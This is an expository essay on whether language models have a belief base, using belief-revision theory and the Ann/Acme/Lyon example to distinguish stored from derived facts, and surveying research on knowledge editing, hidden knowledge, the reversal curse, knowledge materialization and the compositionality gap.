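# A language model's belief base: which facts are stored and which are derived when it answers

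## What is a belief base, and why ask whether a language model has one?

In the theory of belief change, a belief base is the set of statements an agent believes in their own right, rather than because they follow from other beliefs. The agent accepts many other statements only because they follow from the base, and these are called derived beliefs. Someone who knows that Ann works at Acme and that Acme is in Lyon can infer that Ann works in Lyon without having learned it separately. If that person finds out that Ann never worked at Acme, the belief that she works in Lyon loses its support and should be dropped too. A neighbour who has seen Ann walk to an office in Lyon every morning has independent grounds for that belief, and can keep it even after learning that Ann never worked at Acme.

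A language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. It may correctly answer where Ann works, where Acme is, and in which city Ann works. We cannot tell from those answers whether the model is like the first person or the neighbour. It might store the third fact, or it might work it out from the other two each time someone asks. The difference matters when someone wants to change or remove what the model holds about Ann.

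### Belief sets and belief bases

The formal study of belief change grew out of computer scientists' need for procedures to update databases and philosophers' interest in what makes a change of mind rational. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the problem with a database that holds four items: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. A program that can draw inferences will derive that the bird is white. If the bird then turns out to be black, adding this fact makes the database contradict itself, so at least one of the four original items must be removed, and logic alone does not determine which.

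The dominant theory of such changes dates from 1985, when Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change*, studied how to eliminate a proposition from a theory and how to introduce one. It goes by their initials, AGM. An AGM agent's beliefs form a belief set *K*, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it:

*K* = Cn(*K*)

Here Cn(*A*) is the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences *A*. Cn meets three conditions. Every sentence in *A* is among the consequences of *A*, adding sentences to *A* never removes a consequence, and taking the consequences of Cn(*A*) adds nothing new. Three kinds of change apply to *K*. Expansion adds a sentence along with whatever follows from it. Contraction removes a sentence, and enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence while keeping *K* consistent, usually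 by first contracting by the sentence's negation and then expanding by the sentence.

No real agent has a belief set in its head, because any non-trivial belief set is infinite, as Almeida and Casals point out in *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, and that people routinely fall short of their commitments. This reading suits language models rather well, since a model can hold two facts and still fail to produce a third that follows from them.

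Almeida and Casals also list a more specific complaint against AGM, which is that a belief set doesn't mark which of its sentences the agent derived. Hansson gives the example of someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. Her belief set then also contains "Either Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* or Charles Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", with the same status, although nobody would hold that belief for its own sake. A belief base *B* is a set of sentences, usually finite, that need not contain its own consequences, so it removes the problem by leaving such sentences out. The agent's belief set is then Cn(*B*), and her derived beliefs are the sentences in Cn(*B*) that are not in *B*. All changes are made to the base, and a derived belief that loses its support drops out automatically.

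Ann's case shows what the base adds. Let *a* be "Ann works at Acme" and *l* be "Ann works in Lyon", and take two agents with these bases:

*B*₁ = {*a*, *l*}

*B*₂ = {*a*, if *a* then *l*}

The sentence "if *a* then *l*" represents the fact that Acme is in Lyon, plus the ordinary assumption that people work where their employer is. Both bases have the same consequences, so the two agents agree on every question about Ann that can be expressed in this language. Suppose both then give up *a*. Contracting a base by a sentence means finding the largest parts of the base that do not imply that sentence. *B*₁ has only one such part, {*l*}, so the first agent still believes that Ann works in Lyon. The only such part of *B*₂ is {if *a* then *l*}, which does not settle where Ann works, so the second agent no longer has a view on the city.

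We could not have predicted this from the belief set the two agents share. It contains *l*, and because it contains both *a* and *l* it also contains "Ann works at Acme if and only if she works in Lyon". That sentence and *l* together imply *a*, so an agent who gives up *a* must also give up at least one of them, and nothing in the set determines which. AGM theorists therefore pair the belief set with a selection function, a rule for choosing what to keep, and give the two agents different rules. In a belief base, the structure of the base determines what to keep.

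In Hansson's own version of the example, Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob's are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

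A base may also contain a sentence that its other members already imply. The philosopher Hans Rott argues in *Just Because* that one may not delete redundant sentences from a belief base as one could from an axiom system, because the base's original structure carries the information about how to change it. Suppose a third agent has the base {*a*, if *a* then *l*, *l*}. This agent can derive Ann's city but also holds it separately, so it keeps *l* even if it gives up *a*. A language model could easily be in this position, since its training text may have included both the premises and the conclusion. Evidence that a model *can* derive a fact therefore doesn't rule out that it also stores the fact.

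Rott also reports Hansson's argument that no change to a logically closed set stays local, because its sentences are so numerous and so tightly connected by inference. Only a base lets one change a single item and leave the rest alone, which is roughly what people who edit language models want to do.

### How a transformer answers a question

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Anything the model knows about Ann before it reads a question has to be in the weights, but they contain no list of sentences to consult. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a network's designers specify how it learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to investigate empirically whether a model has a belief base and, if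 so, what it contains.

The model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer contains two kinds of component:

- Attention blocks bring in information from other positions. At any position they have access to that position and the ones before it, never to later ones.
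- MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward blocks) work on one position at a time and take in nothing from the others.

Neither kind of block replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, in the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the state after layer ℓ is the initial state plus the sum of all the updates so far:

*h*^(ℓ) = *h*^(0) + Σ (updates from layers 1 to ℓ)

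This running sum is called the residual stream, and a component can affect components in later layers only through it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To write a sentence, the model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

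Answering a question may require one stored fact or a chain of two. Researchers in this area write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ann, employer, Acme). A single fact of this form is called a one-hop fact. "In which city is Ann's employer?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining two one-hop facts. *DiscoLoop* (2026), a paper on multi-hop reasoning, defines such a question by a starting entity *e*₁ and two relations *r*₁ and *r*₂. The answer is the entity *e*₃ for which there is a unique *e*₂ such that (*e*₁, *r*₁, *e*₂) and (*e*₂, *r*₂, *e*₃) are both facts. The middle entity, *e*₂, is called the bridge entity. In the example it is Acme, which the question does not name.

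A model can get from Ann to Lyon through Acme in two ways. It can write out its reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. Once the text contains "Ann works at Acme", every later forward pass has the bridge entity as input, and the remaining question is close to a one-hop question about Acme. The model can also answer immediately, with Lyon as its first word. Any combining of the facts must then happen inside a single forward pass, which is called latent composition. Each layer runs once, in a fixed order, so the hidden states must already contain something that stands for Acme before the model reaches whichever layers can supply Acme's city.

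A right answer is no proof that any of this took place. One can treat each relation as a function and write the two-hop fact as

city(employer(Ann)) = Lyon

and then ask, as in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), whether a model breaks the query into its single steps or encodes the combined relation directly. In the vocabulary of belief change, a model that goes through the steps has *l* as a derived belief. A model with a direct link from Ann to Lyon has *l* in its base. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) contains a similar division, between explicit beliefs, which appear as such in the training data, and implicit beliefs, which the model assembles by combining pieces of information or by analogy. "Belief" there means only a proposition that the model treats as true, whether or not it is true, and nothing in the Ann example needs a richer notion.

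The model may also never draw the conclusion at all, a possibility with no counterpart in logic, because latent composition is unreliable. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models that correctly store A→B and B→C often fail to get from A to C. For such a model, *l* belongs to Cn(*B*), and so to what Levi would call the model's commitments, but the model does not act on it.

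### Editing a model as belief revision

Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it holds a new version of a particular fact. The aim may be to update the model, correct an error or remove sensitive information without the expense of retraining. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this "is essentially belief revision" and inherits that subject's long-standing problems. An editing method takes a prompt such as "Ann works at" and adjusts the weights until the model completes it with the new employer instead of the old one. The people who develop these methods also want the model's other answers to change where the new fact bears on them and to stay the same where it does not. The second requirement is called locality.

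Suppose Ann moves from Acme to a firm called Bolt, and the model already holds that Bolt is in Turin. An engineer edits only the fact about Ann's employer. If the model derives Ann's city from her employer, its answer to "In which city does Ann work?" should change to Turin without a second edit, provided the first edit changed whatever the derivation uses. If the weights also contain a separate link from Ann to Lyon, the edit may not change that link. In that case, the model will answer in separate conversations that Ann works at Bolt, that Bolt is in Turin, and that Ann works in Lyon. The edit should not change the model's answers that Acme and Ann's former colleagues are in Lyon.

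*B*₂ and *B*₁ differ in the same way, so the same edit can be enough for one fact and too little for another. Deleting a stored conclusion also achieves little if the model can derive it again from the remaining premises.

Ann's move differs from the case in which she never worked at Acme. Logicians use "revision" for new information about an unchanged world and "update" for a world that has changed, and the two follow different rules. In Hansson's example, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If the agent learns that the item is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. It should not conclude this if it learns instead that someone has since put a book there. Knowledge editing is used for both revision and update, usually without specifying which. If Ann has changed employers, "Lyon" is still the right answer to a question about where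 she used to work, but if the edit corrects an error, there may be no reason to give that answer at all.

Hase and colleagues also measured how far edits spread. They generated a corpus of sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added dependencies between the facts, so that, for example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. They trained a transformer from scratch on this corpus and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the exact probability that a rational agent should assign to each related statement after an edit, and the edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from these. The result does not carry over directly to two-hop facts, because Ann's city follows from her employer's much more tightly than an occupation follows from a school.

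It is hard to tell what causes such failures. Hase and colleagues suggest that the editing method may be at fault, that the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or that it may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. They also doubt that editing uses any learned skill of revising beliefs. A few steps of training on "Ann works at Bolt" look much like ordinary next-token training, and the text used in pretraining stays fixed, so nothing in pretraining requires the model to learn how one new fact should change the others.

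Another, more mundane possibility in Ann's example is that the model never connected her city with her employer. In that case, even a perfect edit to the employer would not change the model's answer about the city.

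## What would make a fact stored rather than derived?

In the theory of belief change, logicians stipulate which sentences belong to an agent's base, but nobody can do that for a language model. Finding out whether "Ann works in Lyon" is in a model's base requires a criterion that applies to weights and answers, and there are at least four candidates. A fact might count as stored because it appeared in the training text, because the model can give it immediately, because it has its own trace in the weights, or because the model would keep it even after losing the facts it follows from. These criteria agree in the easy cases but conflict in several that matter to someone who wants to edit the model.

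### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is whether the training text stated the fact. A model stores "Ann works in Lyon" if the fact appeared in a training document, and derives it if the documents gave only her employer and the employer's location. This criterion underlies the division between explicit and implicit beliefs in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*. In the paper's example of an implicit belief, a model combines "fish have gills" with a remark that swallows fly as if swimming, and forms the false belief that swallows are fish.

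However, the criterion is about the model's history, and an editor has to work with its present weights. A model can train on a sentence and retain nothing of it, as the paper's own experiments suggest. Its training set includes only those questions from HotpotQA, a collection of trivia questions, for which both the question and the answer occurred in the pretraining text. OLMo, an open model with seven billion weights, answered 93.1% of these correctly before any correction, and Pythia, an open model of similar size, answered 86.9%. On questions that had not passed this check, they scored 42.9% and 34.3%. Having seen the text clearly helps, but it isn't sufficient and apparently isn't necessary, although the models may have seen the same facts in other words. It is also unclear what counts as stating a fact. A document that describes Ann's tram ride to her desk in Lyon doesn't contain the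 sentence, but it would be odd to say that a model that learned her city from this document had derived it from Acme's address.

A criterion based on speed, which doesn't depend on the training text, counts a fact as stored if the model can produce it in one forward pass, without writing any reasoning first. Kirsh (1990) provides a philosophical precedent in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, which held that whether information is explicit depends more on how easily a system can get at it and use it than on whether one can point to a symbol for it. For example, "12" and "the square root of 144" stand for the same number, but a reader has to work out the number from the second expression.

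This standard oddly counts some facts as stored even when a transformer derives them. A forward pass runs through the same layers whatever the question, so composing an answer from two facts takes no longer than looking up a single fact. If the model gets from Ann to Acme and from Acme to Lyon in one pass, it reaches Lyon as quickly as Acme, and the standard puts Ann's city in the belief base even though the weights hold no separate record of it.

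Philosophers who distinguish explicit from implicit belief have often had such a record in mind. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), calls a belief explicit if it involves a mental representation with that content. Implicit beliefs include those one could easily infer from the explicit ones. For example, someone who explicitly believes that the earth has exactly one sun implicitly believes that it doesn't have two, or three. Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) similarly calls information explicit only if some physical structure in the system encodes it and the system can read it. The counterpart in a language model would be a trace in the weights for Ann's city that an engineer could change without changing the traces for her employer or Acme's location.

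Dennett also gave a reason to doubt that every useful belief has such a trace. He described a chess program whose designer remarked that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was a good guide to the program's play, but the code contained no explicit rule to that effect. A model's tendency to say "Lyon" after "Ann works in" could similarly come from weights that are also used for thousands of other facts.

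In practice, the part of a model identified as storing a fact may also affect only some ways of asking about it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt a model's input and then restore its internal states one by one to find which of them brings back the right answer. Researchers used this method to find a layer that matters for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and edited it so that the model output "Rome". The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

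A successful edit also doesn't prove that the original fact was stored. Suppose a model has no stored link from Ann to Lyon and derives her city each time from the facts that she works at Acme and that Acme is in Lyon. An engineer can still train it to answer "Turin" while it still answers that Ann works at Acme and that Acme is in Lyon. The edit would have created a new entry that overrides the derivation. To show that the old fact was stored separately, the engineer would have to remove it without removing those two facts, and then find that the model could no longer give the answer or could give it only by another route.

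The last criterion is whether a fact survives changes to the facts it could be derived from. If Ann's employer changes and the model still answers "Lyon", it stored her city independently of her employer. Of the four criteria, this is the closest to the theory of belief change. In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) introduced a related tool, the belief graph, which maps how a model's beliefs depend on one another. They found only limited consistency between beliefs.

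"Lyon" may also survive the edit even if the model derives it. The edit may have changed the answer to one question about Ann's employer but not the state that the derivation uses. The model may also have another way to derive the city. If it holds that Ann belongs to the Lyon branch of a union that assigns members by workplace, it can infer her city without using Acme and without having stored the city. A stored "Lyon" may disappear if an imprecise edit damages everything the model held about Ann.

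The table applies the four criteria to five versions of the example. "Survives" means the model still answers "Lyon" after an edit that actually changes what it holds about Ann's employer.

| How the model comes to answer "Lyon" | Stated in training text | One forward pass | Own trace | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document states it, but Ann and Lyon often occur together and the model links them | derived | stored | stored | stored |
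| A document states it, but the model did not retain it and goes through Acme in one pass | stored | stored | derived | derived |
| No document states it, and the model goes through Acme in one pass | derived | stored | derived | derived |
| A document states it and the model retains it, but gives it only after writing about Ann for a while | stored | derived | stored | stored |
| No document states it, and the model can infer it in one pass from either Acme or the union branch | derived | stored | derived | stored |

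For someone editing a model, the most important test of whether a fact is stored is whether it survives a change to the facts it could be derived from, because the editor needs to predict what else an edit will change. If the fact survives, the most likely reason is that it has a separate trace in the model. Its appearance in the training text and a quick answer are only evidence that it is stored, and a quick answer is weak evidence if the model is good at latent composition, which means combining facts internally without writing out the steps.

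### Beliefs that follow but are not held

These criteria sort the answers a model gives. They don't yet cover the conclusion that follows from what the model holds and that it never reaches. Logicians ran into the same gap with the standard possible-worlds account of belief, begun by Jaakko Hintikka, in which agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, proposed two notions instead of one. Implicit belief is closed under logical consequence, and explicit belief need not be. Writing B for explicit belief, *a* for "Ann works at Acme" and *l* for "Ann works in Lyon", an agent can consistently satisfy

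B*a*, B(if *a* then *l*), and not B*l*

Levesque gets this result by defining explicit belief in terms of "situations", which, unlike possible worlds, may be incomplete or contradictory. A situation can support both *a* and its negation while supporting neither *l* nor its negation. It then supports "if *a* then *l*", because that conditional means "not *a*, or *l*", but it doesn't support *l*. An agent who has not ruled out this situation can therefore believe both premises without believing the conclusion.

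Explicit belief in this logic still includes more than a belief base would. Anyone who explicitly believes *a* also explicitly believes "*a* or *q*" for any *q*, since every situation that supports *a* supports the disjunction. Chalmers raises the same problem for "thought logging", a proposed system that would record everything an AI system believes, wants or supposes. If believing *p* means also believing "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, no log could be complete, so the log would have to cover only the attitudes that are active at a given time, or the most significant ones.

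Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984) fits language models better. An agent in this model has a base *B* and a set of inference rules *R*, which may be too weak to yield everything that follows logically. The agent believes whatever the rules can reach:

Bel(*B*, *R*) = {φ : φ is derivable from *B* by the rules in *R*}

An agent that holds both facts about Ann and Acme but lacks a rule for combining them does not believe that Ann works in Lyon, although this belongs to Cn(*B*). One can think of a network's layers as supplying some rules, and of writing out intermediate steps as making more available. The comparison is imperfect because Konolige's agents can apply a rule any number of times, since their beliefs are closed under their rules, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and may be able to combine facts once but not twice in a row.

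Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. He places a network's dispositional beliefs in its weights and its occurrent beliefs in its activations. A model that works out Ann's city in one pass has an occurrent judgment that she works in Lyon, but the only dispositional beliefs behind it are about Ann's employer and Acme's location. One could object that the model is disposed to say "Lyon" whenever someone asks, and that this disposition is also a belief. *Tacit Belief* (William Lycan, 1986) examines accounts of this kind. One problem with them is that a person who says yes to a new question may have formed the opinion on the spot. Language models are an extreme case, because a forward pass always yields a next token, whether or not the model had any relevant information.

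Chalmers suggests extending thought logs with "reason logging", which would record the earlier attitudes that led to each later one. With such a log, we could see directly whether "Lyon" depended on "Acme". As Chalmers says, broad and reliable techniques for this don't exist yet, so researchers have to infer the dependence from experiments.

### Stored facts that do not surface

All of this assumes that a stored fact shows up when someone asks for it, which is often false. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model holds than it says. They defined knowledge of the answer to a question *q* as the share of pairs of a correct answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *a*′ that a scoring method *S* puts in the right order:

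*K* = share of pairs (*a*, *a*′) for which *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *a*′)

An external *S* may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, including the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. An internal *S* may also use the model's hidden states. The researchers call knowledge hidden if some internal *S* gives a clearly higher *K* than every external *S*.

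Researchers asked three open models, with seven to nine billion weights, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For the internal score, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the hidden state for a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. The probe outperformed every external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, or 7.2% by a stricter count, it ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

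The researchers trained the probe on separate questions so that it wouldn't supply knowledge the model lacks, and ranking many candidates for a single question is harder than telling true statements from false ones in general. A more important limitation is that the model has to read an answer to score it. If it reads "Which company makes the Volvo B58?" together with "Volvo Buses", it can use anything it holds about Volvo Buses, including facts it would never have retrieved from the question alone. The result shows that the weights contain information that settles the question, but not that they contain a link from the question to the answer.

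In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and could do so only through the models' answers. They say a model "encodes" a fact if it can supply it in at least one setting that resembles the original, such as the article itself cut off just before the crucial name. It "knows" the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions about it, in two phrasings and two directions. In each case, most of eight sampled answers had to be right.

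GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without first writing out some reasoning. With reasoning, they still missed 11–12%. Recall was lowest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those. For the most visited pages, it encoded 99.5% of the facts and directly recalled 84.6% of those.

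Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without written reasoning, because a model that reasons can infer a fact it has not stored. The model could still compose facts latently. This is probably a small problem for their figures, since they chose facts that are hard to guess and need only one hop, but it would be a large problem for the same test applied to Ann's city.

Their results also weaken the case for thinking that a model derived an answer if it had to write out reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models built for reasoning could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect a smaller difference if reasoning mainly served to infer missing facts, although a model that lacks a fact often lacks the premises for it as well. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found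 that reasoning helps models answer one-hop questions whose answers are otherwise practically unreachable. However, invented facts in the reasoning make a wrong final answer more likely.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings up the memory, whether or not it is deductive or even intelligible to people. Models don't do this as well as they could by default, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can improve it. If a model writes about Ann's degree and hobbies and then remembers Lyon, it would be wrong to call Lyon derived. If it writes "Ann works at Acme, and Acme is in Lyon", derivation is more likely, but to be sure one would have to change "Acme" in the text and see whether the answer changes to match.

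Hidden knowledge is therefore compatible with the idea of a stored fact, but it changes what counts as evidence for one. Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, notes that cognitive psychology usually distinguishes explicit from implicit knowledge by whether a subject can put the information into words. Applied to models, this test would classify many stored facts as absent. Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, separates explicit representation from explicit knowledge, since a system may explicitly represent something it does not explicitly know. A model that fails a question about Ann's city may still store the answer, so a fair test needs several prompts, including some close to the text where the fact probably appeared.

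### Facts stored in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (2024), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, reported that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer with A when asked about B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that swapping the two names does not always yield a valid inference. A fair test uses a relation *R* and its inverse. It gives a model that has learned *A R B* the inverse and *B*, and checks whether the model supplies *A*. "Ann works at Acme" supports "Acme employs Ann", but "Who works at Acme?" may have hundreds of right answers. "Ann runs Acme" makes a better test because only one person runs Acme.

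The effect persists in models that learn in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The models saw many facts in both directions, so they could have learned that the relation was reversible, but they saw the test facts in only one direction. Their accuracy on questions that reversed the test facts was close to 0%.

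Masked training did better. It makes the model fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, so the model sometimes has to predict the first name from the second. With this training, BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% accuracy on the fictional celebrities. Gemma 3, with four billion weights, reached 45.0% with a version of masking adapted to ordinary language models. When the researchers never blanked out the first name, accuracy fell to 0% again.

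Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse, to see whether the successful models had learned one fact that they could use in both directions. The two states remained far apart. A linear classifier given the step from one hidden state to another could not reliably tell whether it led to the fact's reverse or to a different fact. The different fact was unrelated in the Gemma test and about the same subject in the BERT test. They conclude that the models probably hold two separate entries. The test would miss a nonlinear connection, and the models are small, but the result fits the finding that each direction needed its own training signal.

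Frontier models show a milder version of this failure. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 about facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 82.9% in the order of the source text and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning narrowed the gap from nine points to two. The difference from the near-total failure in the controlled experiments is not surprising, since the web states many Wikipedia facts in both directions, and a model may have learned each.

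On multiple-choice questions the disadvantage vanished. Nine of the thirteen models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model could also answer correctly with the association stored in only one direction. If it has stored that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and "Oasis" is among the options for the band that first played there, it can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the question, without a stored link from the club to the band.

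This is awkward for the comparison with belief bases, since "Ann runs Acme" and "Acme is run by Ann" are logically equivalent. In the theory, an agent who gives up one also gives up the other, but a model may lose only one. The best reply is to make the entries in a model's base directional, so that it may contain a route from Ann to Acme but not the reverse. Answering "In which city is Ann's employer?" then requires a route from Ann to Acme and another from Acme to Lyon. A model that learned the second fact only as "Lyon is home to Acme" could hold facts that logically entail the answer and still be unable to derive it.

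### Whose beliefs are they?

A model learns from text by people who disagree, so some researchers regard it as a simulator of agents. On this view, it has no beliefs of its own and represents those of whichever speaker the context suggests. If Acme's website places Ann in Lyon and an online forum places her in Paris, the model may output "Lyon" in a press release and "Paris" in a forum post. Hase and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whose beliefs an edit should change, since a typical edit is a sentence with no speaker. An edit that fails to carry over to a new context may have changed one simulated speaker's beliefs but not another's.

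Hase and colleagues also give the main reply, which is that after pretraining, developers train models on human judgments of their answers, and this rewards truthful and consistent claims to some extent. Some philosophers think this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues consider it unknown how far such training has gone, and raise the possibility that a model is more like a database. Nobody expects a database to keep its own contents consistent, so the people who built it would be responsible for any contradictions.

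We can apply the four criteria without settling this if we fix the context, for example as a plain factual question to the assistant with no role to play, and speak only of the model's belief base in that context. If the model gives the same answer across many contexts, this qualification hardly matters. If it doesn't, Chalmers suggests treating the case like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. This problem is more likely with contested claims than with a company's location, on which most speakers in the training text will agree.

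### Listing a model's facts

The largest attempts to write down a model's belief base, if it has one, belong to a project called GPTKB. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) began by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, in the form of subject, relation and object. Whenever an object was a named thing, such as MIT, they asked about that next. Ten rounds produced 101 million facts about 2.9 million entities, in 27 hours and for about $3,500. They call the result a "knowledge base", the customary term, but consider "belief base" equally appropriate because it contains false and inconsistent statements. When they checked a sample against web searches, the results supported 31% of the facts and contradicted 7%, and most of the rest were plausible but unconfirmed.

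A later version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), drew 100 million facts from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. The current version is smaller and cleaner. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) notes that language models have no built-in register of entities. A list based on names will therefore treat "New York City" and "The Big Apple" as two places, and the city of Munich and the film *Munich* as one thing. In the new method, the model works out which entity each name refers to as it comes up, using the fact in which the name appeared. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities, and human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 to be true.

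GPTKB in effect assumes a loose form of the one-pass criterion, in which whatever the model readily states on request is in the base. The form is loose because the model writes a list of facts about each subject, and the facts already written become input for the next one. Asked about Ann, the model might write (Ann, employer, Acme) and then derive (Ann, place of work, Lyon) from it. The list would include both facts without marking the second as derived.

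The list is not closed under consequence either. The first version contained 318,000 statements that one person is another's spouse, but only 8,000 of them had a matching statement in the other direction. The reversal curse may explain some of this, but the model also returns only a selection of facts for each person, and it may spell a name differently the second time. GPTKB therefore records neither a belief base nor a belief set, because it contains some conclusions that a base would leave out and lacks many that a belief set would have to include.

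The list is also only a sample, so a fact's absence from it is weak evidence that the model doesn't hold that fact. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated the procedure on small topics such as ancient Babylon. Ten runs with GPT-4.1-mini and identical settings all finished and produced lists of similar length, but only about a third of the items in one list exactly matched those in another. Many others matched closely in meaning. In Italian, German or French, the process was still generating slight variations on existing names after 96 hours, and they had to stop it.

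### Four positions a conclusion can have

For a conclusion such as "Ann works in Lyon", where the model can supply both premises, the useful distinctions concern what the answer depends on:

- *Stored*: the weights contain a route from Ann to Lyon that does not depend on Acme or on other premises, so the model can still give the answer after those premises change. It may need a favourable prompt, or some writing to jog its recall.
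- *Composed in one pass*: the model answers at once, but only because it combines the two facts inside the network. If either premise changes, so does the answer.
- *Composed only in writing*: the model gets to Lyon once it has written down that Ann works at Acme, and cannot get there without such a step.
- *Never drawn*: the model gives both premises when asked for them separately, but does not reach the conclusion either way.

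A model can store a fact and also be able to derive it without writing out the steps, just as a belief base can contain a sentence that its other sentences imply. A correct immediate answer does not show whether the model stored or derived the fact, because the model may have learned a shortcut that bypasses the bridge entity, the entity that links the two premises. To tell the two apart, researchers have to estimate what the model could have memorised or intervene on the premises. If the immediate answer is wrong, the model may still have stored the fact and failed to recall it, or it may be able to derive the fact in writing. Researchers have to measure how often models recall both premises but fail to combine them.

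## How often do models fail to combine two facts they can each recall?

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual name for this failure, the compositionality gap, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They also asked for each fact separately. The gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets both single facts right. Larger GPT-3 models recalled more single facts, but the gap did not shrink with size.

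Researchers who study answers given without written reasoning often report the opposite share, latent composability:

latent composability = (questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both single facts right)

Suppose a model knows the employers of 1,000 people and the city each employer is in. If it immediately names the right city for 600 of these people, its latent composability is 60% and its compositionality gap is 40%. Both percentages exclude people for whom the model is missing either fact, because otherwise gaps in its knowledge would be counted as failures to combine facts.

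### The gap in newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the gap now shrinks with size but doesn't close. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion weights) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), and from 74% to 49% between OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 32 billion weights. But the Llama model with 70 billion weights did as well as the instruction-tuned one with 405 billion.

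Only two of the four tasks behind these averages chain facts about the world. One goes from a park to its country's capital, and the other from a book to its author's year of birth. The remaining tasks are to translate a word's antonym into Spanish and to add 100 to a number and double the result. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the model had to infer the question before answering it. Each prompt gave ten solved examples, such as book titles followed by years, and then a new title.

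On a longer list of 18 tasks, a Llama model with three billion parameters failed to combine the steps in 20% to 100% of the cases where it could do each step separately, depending on the task. How often it could do all the steps did not predict how often it solved the whole task. Recalling facts and combining them therefore seem to be fairly separate abilities, at least in a model of this size.

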